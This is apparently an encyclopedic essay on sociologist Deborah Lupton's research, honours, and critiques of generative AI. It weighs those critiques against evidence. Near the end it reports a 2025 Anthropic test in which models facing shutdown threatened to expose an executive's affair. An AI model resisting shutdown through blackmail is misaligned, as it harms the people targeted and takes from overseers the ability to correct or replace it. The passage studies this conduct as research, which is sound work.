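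The comparison works well for some data. In the workshop on digital memories, Kate designed jewellery with storage chips inside, and Devesh, a project manager, liked the thought of leaving something tangible after his death. But a company can copy a location record without taking it from its owner, which is impossible with a kidney. Many data also concern several people at once. Nor did the workshop participants treat all their data as part of themselves, since they were fairly relaxed about anyone seeing what they bought.

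An earlier study, *Thinking With Care About Personal Data Profiling* (Lupton, 2020), raises a similar difficulty for the idea that data are part of the person. In it, 40 Australian adults answered questions online about their "data persona", a version of themselves that others could assemble from their digital traces. Most thought such a profile could never capture their "real selves". They knew about targeted advertising and mostly found profiling helpful, and few felt personally at risk. These findings support Lupton's complaint that scholars too often portray the public as helpless.

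The participants' circumstances may also help explain their calm. They were the first 40 members of a research company's panels to volunteer. More than two-thirds were under 40, and over half had some university education. Lupton cites American research in which poorer people felt more threatened than richer people by the loss or theft of their financial information.

A sceptic might add that if the ability to act is spread across people, phones and data, it becomes harder to hold a company responsible for what it does. Lupton accepts that it is important to identify misuse and the duties of institutions, and the lab's questions about benefit and harm reflect the same concern. But the theory by itself does little to identify either, so she still needs her older argument about who profits.

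She has continued to test these ideas with people who know their data well. In *Sharing Is Caring*, Lupton (2021) interviewed long-term Australian self-trackers about privacy and sharing what they record. These interviews helped fill a gap left by *The Quantified Self*, which had relied mostly on published material.

### Masks, the pandemic and animals

COVID-19 reached Australia about a year after Lupton started at UNSW, and her next two books were about it. She wrote *The Face Mask in COVID Times: A Sociomaterial Analysis* (2021) with Clare Southerton, Clark and Watson. The subtitle suggests an approach close to that of *Data Selves*, applied to masks instead of digital data. Masks suit this approach because they are medical devices that people also feel on their faces and that show others what the wearer believes.

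*COVID Societies: Theorising the Coronavirus Crisis* (2022) applies social theory to the pandemic as a whole. Lupton was well prepared for the subject, having studied another new virus, HIV, in the early 1990s and theories of risk for the rest of that decade.

In *The Internet of Animals* (2023) she turned to relationships between people and animals in the digital age. Pet owners film their cats and fit their dogs with GPS collars, and farmers monitor livestock with sensors. The subject suits a more-than-human perspective well because animals have lives of their own but no say in the data people collect about them.

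### ADM+S, a commission and the immunity grant

Much of Lupton's recent work is part of the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). Its researchers study what happens when software makes or guides decisions that people used to make, for example about welfare payments or medical treatment. Julian Thomas of RMIT University in Melbourne leads the centre, which spans nine universities. The centre paid for part of the workshop study.

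Lupton is one of the 18 chief investigators, or senior researchers, on the ADM+S grant. She also leads the centre's group at UNSW, known as the UNSW node. The node's other chief investigators are the computer scientist Flora Salim and Jackie Leach Scully, who directs UNSW's Disability Innovation Institute. Lupton has two further roles that span the centre's universities. ADM+S describes its structure as four focus areas, on parts of life where automated decisions are common, and four research programs, on the components of automated systems. Lupton leads the health focus area and co-leads the People program, which covers those who design, use or live with such systems.

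Her UNSW profile dates the centre's grant from 2020 to 2026, which would mean the centre is about to close. But according to UNSW's *automated decision making and society*, the funding lasts until 2027, and the centre's current projects run from 2024 to 2027. ADM+S's *2024 Annual Report released* (2025) refers to a "seven-year life". The difference is probably because a seven-year grant that started partway through 2020 would run into 2027.

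The centre was still active in late 2026. In April, ADM+S (2026) reported that it had begun mapping how Australians are adopting generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. In November, it reported on its researchers' evidence to an inquiry into a "digital duty of care".

UNSW still listed Lupton as node leader, health leader and People co-leader in June 2026. In October, the Australian Academy of Health and Medical Sciences still described her as SHARP Professor and leader of the Vitalities Lab.

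Outside UNSW, she was a commissioner on the Lancet and Financial Times Commission on Governing Health Futures 2030, subtitled *Growing Up in a Digital World*. An older ADM+S profile dates her service from 2019 to 2021. Her service came soon after two international projects on young people's use of health technology, one on school health and physical education and the other on "healthy lifestyle" devices.

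The largest project Lupton currently leads is a study of how the public understands the immune system and people's relations with microbes. The Australian Research Council awarded it A$534,923 for 2025 to 2027. Lupton is first chief investigator, with Mark Davis of Monash University and Kerryn Drysdale of UNSW. She had earlier touched on the immune system in "Panic computing" (1994).

She has had a smaller role on other grants. She was sixth chief investigator on "Cardiac AI", a 2022–2024 medical project that used deep learning, a form of artificial intelligence, to predict and prevent further cardiac problems in heart patients.

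### Honours and rankings

Seven honours appear on Lupton's UNSW research profile, beginning while she was at Canberra.

| Year | Honour | What it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Fellow, Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia | A distinguished contribution to the social sciences, with international recognition |
| 2018 | Honorary Doctorate of Social Science, University of Copenhagen | Outstanding contributions to sociology |
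| 2021 | Clarivate Highly Cited Researchers list | Publications that other researchers cite unusually often |
| 2021 | Award of the Australasian Council of Deans of Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, international category | Leadership in excellence and innovation |
| 2022 | Fellow, Royal Society of New South Wales | Standing in her field, in a learned society that covers the sciences and humanities |
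| 2023 | Honorary Doctorate of Health in the Digital Society, University of Skövde, Sweden | Work on health and digital technology |
| 2024 | Fellow, Australian Academy of Health and Medical Sciences | Three decades of research on illness, medicine, public health and health communication |

The Foundation for the Sociology of Health and Illness also shortlisted *The Quantified Self* for its book prize in 2017.

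Existing fellows of the social sciences academy elect new ones after a long nomination process. The University of Canberra (2017) attributed Lupton's election to her work at its News & Media Research Centre. This gave Canberra somewhat too much credit, since she had joined only in 2014 and had written most of her books before then. Her 2024 election to a national academy of health and medicine is perhaps more striking, because she had trained in a medical school and was elected partly for criticising assumptions she met there, which she had done for much of her career.

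In April 2018 League of Scholars, a data company in Sydney, ranked Lupton first in the world in digital sociology and in the sociology of health and fitness, and second in medical sociology and in sociocultural theory. Perry reports that the company examined more than 1.4 million researchers and ranked them by total citations over five years. Lupton had 9,309 citations from 2013 to mid-March 2018, or roughly 1,800 a year.

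A citation total of that size shows that a great many researchers find her work useful, but not necessarily that they agree with her, since a citation disputing *The Quantified Self* counts as much as one building on it. Introductory books are also often cited for other people's ideas that they explain, so some of the credit for *Risk* may belong to Beck, Douglas and Foucault. Ranking first also means less in a small field, and digital sociology was still small in 2018.

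Citation totals also favour people who publish a lot, partly because they cite themselves. Lupton wrote or co-wrote 15 of the 49 works cited in *Data Feelings*. Self-citation is normal for researchers continuing a long project, but it raises their scores unless the compiler of a ranking removes it.

Profiles of Lupton give different numbers of books, mostly because they date from different years. Canberra and UNSW both gave 16 in 2017 and 2018. *Data Selves* brought the total to 17. The Governing Health Futures commission gave 19 in about 2021, counting both pandemic books, one of them still forthcoming. *The Internet of Animals* brought the total to 20, the figure on her staff profile in April 2026. These totals evidently leave out new editions, which UNSW's *Select Publications* lists separately, so a count from that list would differ. *Living Futures*, which Lupton announced in *New book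 out* (2026) that August, brings the total to 21, and *Generative AI*, which she had finished by October according to *New book in production* (2026), will bring it to 22.

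## Recent books and public writing on artificial intelligence and the future

Lupton came to artificial intelligence through her work on self-tracking. From 2016 to 2018 she belonged to an international network on "self-tracking and automatised bodies", coordinated by Martin Berg of Malmö University and funded by a Swedish research foundation. From 2019 to 2021 the foundation funded a second network under Berg, with several of the same members, on "re-humanising automated decision making". The two subjects are closely related, since a fitness band that prompts its wearer to walk automates a small decision. UNSW lists both networks among Lupton's grants.

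Lupton, Berg and two other members of these networks, Sarah Pink and Minna Ruckenstein, then edited *Everyday Automation* (2022), a collection on how people experience and anticipate new technologies. By then Lupton had also joined ADM+S. According to UNSW, she and two colleagues published a chapter in 2024 on using art and the senses to imagine automated futures.

Lupton turned to generative AI later. In her July 2023 interview on digital sociology, more sophisticated chatbots were only one item in a list of recent changes. By 2026 she was blogging about generative AI regularly and writing a book on it. She had also come to oppose it outright, and titled a post of 8 May 2026 "Why I object to and reject generative AI". That is blunter than her work on self-tracking, in which she criticised the companies but also reported what people liked about their devices.

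### Generative AI in qualitative research

One of Lupton's objections to AI concerns its use in her own field, qualitative research. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) sets out a position held by 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries. Lupton is one of the statement's five named authors.

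Their main example is reflexive thematic analysis. A researcher using this method reads interview transcripts closely, labels passages and develops the labels into themes, while considering how her own background affects what she notices. The statement gives two reasons for keeping generative AI out of such work: the method requires "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher", which software is not, and the technology conflicts with social and environmental justice.

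The argument from method does not depend on how well the software performs. Even if a model produced the same themes as a skilled researcher, the signatories could still object that nobody with a life and a point of view had arrived at them. This agrees with Lupton's view that researchers help to produce their data. But the argument applies only to some kinds of research. A hospital that wants to know what 500 patients complained about may need an accurate summary rather than a reflexive analysis, and much of the sorting in Lupton's own content analysis of AIDS coverage was similarly straightforward.

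The argument from justice is far broader, because it would count against using generative AI for almost anything, including that hospital's summary. But it depends on facts about data centres and working conditions that a statement of position cannot establish. The number of signatories shows that many experienced researchers feel strongly, but not what share of the field agrees with them.

### Collages, zines and disgust

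Lupton (2026) tried to make some of those facts visible in *Visualising Generative AI with Collage*, in February 2026. She took screenshots of words used to describe generative AI in academic articles, news stories and activists' reports, and combined them with her own photographs and old prints from public archives. The phrases she collected included "parasitic computation", for the exploitation of badly paid data workers, and "predatory data", for the industry's threat to privacy.

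Lupton's model was Better Images of AI, an initiative that asks illustrators to stop depicting AI as a humanoid robot, a glowing brain or a magical force. She wanted to show the physical side of the technology, which users seldom see. She pasted a stock picture of data servers into archival landscapes to show how badly they fit, and changed the colour of a mushroom in a botanical print to suggest global warming and bushfires. For one collage she made a poem from other people's sentences, taking the first stanza from internet articles and the next two from Australians' accounts of living through fires and floods.

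Lupton's doctorate examined how newspaper metaphors influenced readers, and in this booklet she uses metaphors to influence readers herself. She says she wants to provoke thought and feeling. But two of the words she collected, "parasitic" and "degenerative", are borrowed from biology and disease, and in "Panic computing" she had shown how much moral judgment such borrowings can carry. The collages are effective as protest, but they give no figures for emissions, water or wages, so readers who doubt the claims will find little reason to change their minds.

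In April, Lupton published a more practical work, a small booklet of common technical terms explained in plain English, for readers to print, fold and staple. She had compiled the list while writing her book on generative AI, to help herself understand how the systems work. In *Generative AI explainer zine now out* (2026), she hoped it would help others "cut through the mystique, hype and anthropomorphism" around the technology. Anthropomorphism means describing a thing as if it were a person.

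On 15 August she posted "Abject AI: how can disgust as praxis help us fight Big AI hype?" "Praxis" means theory put into action, and in social theory the "abject" is usually whatever people reject in horror so that they can feel clean and whole. This is a surprising question from Lupton. Newspapers of the 1980s had encouraged disgust at gay men, and *Fat* dealt with the contempt people feel for large bodies. Disgust at a powerful company is less cruel than disgust at a sick person, but it is no more reliable for judging whether a particular accusation is true.

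Lupton has also studied what Australians know and feel about the environmental effects of generative AI, in research covered by a press report of 17 June 2026, *Study Findings from University of New South Wales Sydney Broaden Understanding* (2026). The study's title quotes the claim "Just one prompt is enough to kill a tree". This is literally false, because a single text prompt uses very little electricity and the environmental concern is about enormous numbers of prompts and the buildings that process them. The quotation marks suggest that Lupton is reporting a belief rather than endorsing it. If members of the public do talk this way, they have noticed the problem she wants them to notice but have a poor idea of its size, and her explainer would help them more than her collages.

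### *Living Futures*

Routledge published Lupton's *Living Futures* on 24 August 2026. The book, with 166 pages of main text, is about how people imagine and make futures in their everyday lives. It brings together history, anthropology, sociology, geography and the arts. Lupton's overview of the book does not mention AI.

She begins with divination and fortune telling, from antiquity to the present. These practices helped people deal with uncertainty and also served political and economic ends. A king who consulted an oracle before a war might gain some peace of mind, and a favourable answer also gave him an argument for fighting. This extends her work on risk, which was mostly about modern experts and their calculations. Risk scores and horoscopes both help anxious people deal with uncertainty, though only the scores can be reliably checked against what happens later.

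Lupton also asks in the book who takes part in thinking about the future and who is left out. A city planning for 2050, for example, might consult economists and property developers but not the children who will live there. She argues that social groups experience time differently, so a plan that suits one group's sense of the future may not suit another's. Following her more-than-human perspective, she extends the question to the animals, things, landscapes and ecosystems that share people's futures.

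That extension is difficult because a river cannot speak for itself in planning. Somebody has to represent it, and choosing that person raises the question of exclusion again. Lupton's remedy seems to lie partly in "creative futuring", her term for using creative methods to open up how people imagine the future, which she discusses in her last main chapter. Such methods can certainly bring more people into the conversation, but it is less clear whether they give anyone more say over what a government or a company then builds.

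A reader, Anna CohenMiller, commented on Lupton's announcement of the book that she had moved away from Routledge because of AI training on its authors' texts, and asked whether Lupton had found a way to opt out. Lupton replied that she knew of no major publisher that avoids this. She added that AI companies take her work anyway, and that 16 of her books "were in the Anthropopic database", evidently meaning a dataset used by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

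CohenMiller objected to what a publisher does with its authors' work, and Lupton to companies that, in her word, "steal" it. An author can respond to CohenMiller's complaint by changing publishers, at least in principle, but that would not stop the companies Lupton criticised. Lupton saw no alternative, and Routledge will also publish her book attacking the AI industry.

### *Generative AI*

Lupton had finished that book by 2 October 2026, and it should appear around April 2027 in the Routledge Shortcuts series. Until then, readers can judge its argument only from the overview and chapter summaries she posted on her blog.

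Lupton starts from the idea that AI systems are "sociocultural artefacts". People in particular places, with particular interests, make and sell them, and advertising, news and films affect how everyone else understands them. A chatbot that calls itself "I" and apologises for its mistakes does so because of how a company trained it, and the company could have trained it differently. Lupton traces this history from the 1950s, when the term "artificial intelligence" was first used. Her second chapter sets out the theories she finds useful, including several she has used for decades, such as Foucault's account of power and the analysis of rhetoric and imagery.

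Lupton next argues that the industry hides its workers. Large numbers of people label data, check answers and remove disturbing material, many of them for low pay in poorer countries. She writes that they labour "behind the scenes to perpetuate the illusion that AI models are intelligent". Users who get a fluent answer see only the machine and credit it with work that people did.

The book then turns to daily life. Lupton focuses on what happens when a lonely person talks to an AI companion every night, or when a company markets a talking toy to children, and sets aside what she calls "overblown claims" that generative AI will soon control humans. The third chapter reviews research on how people use such products and how much they trust them. It also covers leaks of private information, racial and sexual bias, and fraud using fake images and cloned voices.

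That chapter ends by examining how some people ascribe personhood to AI models "in the context of racist and eugenicist viewpoints". Such a history might explain why certain people find the idea of AI personhood attractive, but it would not settle whether the idea is right, since others could reach it from different starting points, such as by asking which kinds of being can suffer.

The fourth chapter is about institutions, and its examples include newsrooms, hospitals, welfare offices and autonomous weapons. Lupton warns that workers may lose skills as software takes over their tasks, and that others may never acquire those skills, which she calls "never skilling". A junior doctor who has always had software to draft her notes, for example, may never learn to decide what belongs in them. Lupton also argues that AI has deepened discrimination against already disadvantaged groups.

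In the last chapter she admits that the companies' wealth and power make it difficult to see a way towards something better. She still calls for an ethics of care, solidarity and sustainability, and describes workers' movements, campaigns against data centres, and projects by artists and designers as examples of how communities can fight back.

### Power and capability

Lupton's claims about power, labour and harm are largely separate from her claims about what AI can do. She could be right that companies exploit data workers and wrong that their models' intelligence is an illusion. Strong evidence against her claims about capability existed before she finished the book.

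In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and scored high enough for a gold medal. Human workers help to train models like these, but the problems were new and the models worked on them unaided. Lupton could reply that intelligence involves more than solving problems, and that a model has no body, feelings or place in society. That is a reasonable view of what the word should mean, but it gives no reason to think that the systems can't do difficult intellectual work.

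Her dismissal of claims about control needs a smaller correction. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading models, including its own, in fictional companies where they could read and send email. In one scenario, a model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several developers often responded by threatening to expose him. Anthropic had deliberately left them few other options, and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

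One such test suggests that dangerous behaviour by AI systems is more than a story told by the industry or science fiction. It also blurs Lupton's contrast between distant fears and mundane harms, since blackmail is a very ordinary kind of abuse. The test does not show that AI will soon control humans, and Lupton may well be right about that.

Neither result affects her arguments about surveillance, the environmental harm from data centres, the use of authors' books or the treatment of data workers, whom a company can underpay whether or not its models prove theorems. Her warning about lost skills becomes stronger if the systems work well, because employers then have more reason to hand tasks over to them. The finished book will still need separate evidence for each of these arguments, on matters such as wages, energy use and rates of error.

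Ben Green of the University of Michigan offers critics a way to make such arguments without underrating the technology. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) argues that hype is harmful because of what it helps the industry do, not because it misdescribes AI. On this view, hype concentrates money and power in a few companies, spreads AI rapidly across sectors and leaves the public with little say. A critic who holds this view can accept the Olympiad results and still oppose the companies just as firmly. Lupton's case would be stronger if she argued this way and dropped the claim about illusion.

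Green also thinks that teaching people about AI is the wrong response to hype, and prefers "contestation", which means undermining the standing of those who promote it and organising to pursue other futures. This is partly a challenge to Lupton, who describes her collages as a contribution to "critical AI literacy". But the disagreement is not very deep, because Lupton's kind of literacy includes knowing who profits, and the campaigns in her final chapter are close to what Green recommends. Lupton also co-wrote a submission with five others to a New South Wales parliamentary committee on data centres in the state, according to APO's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* page.
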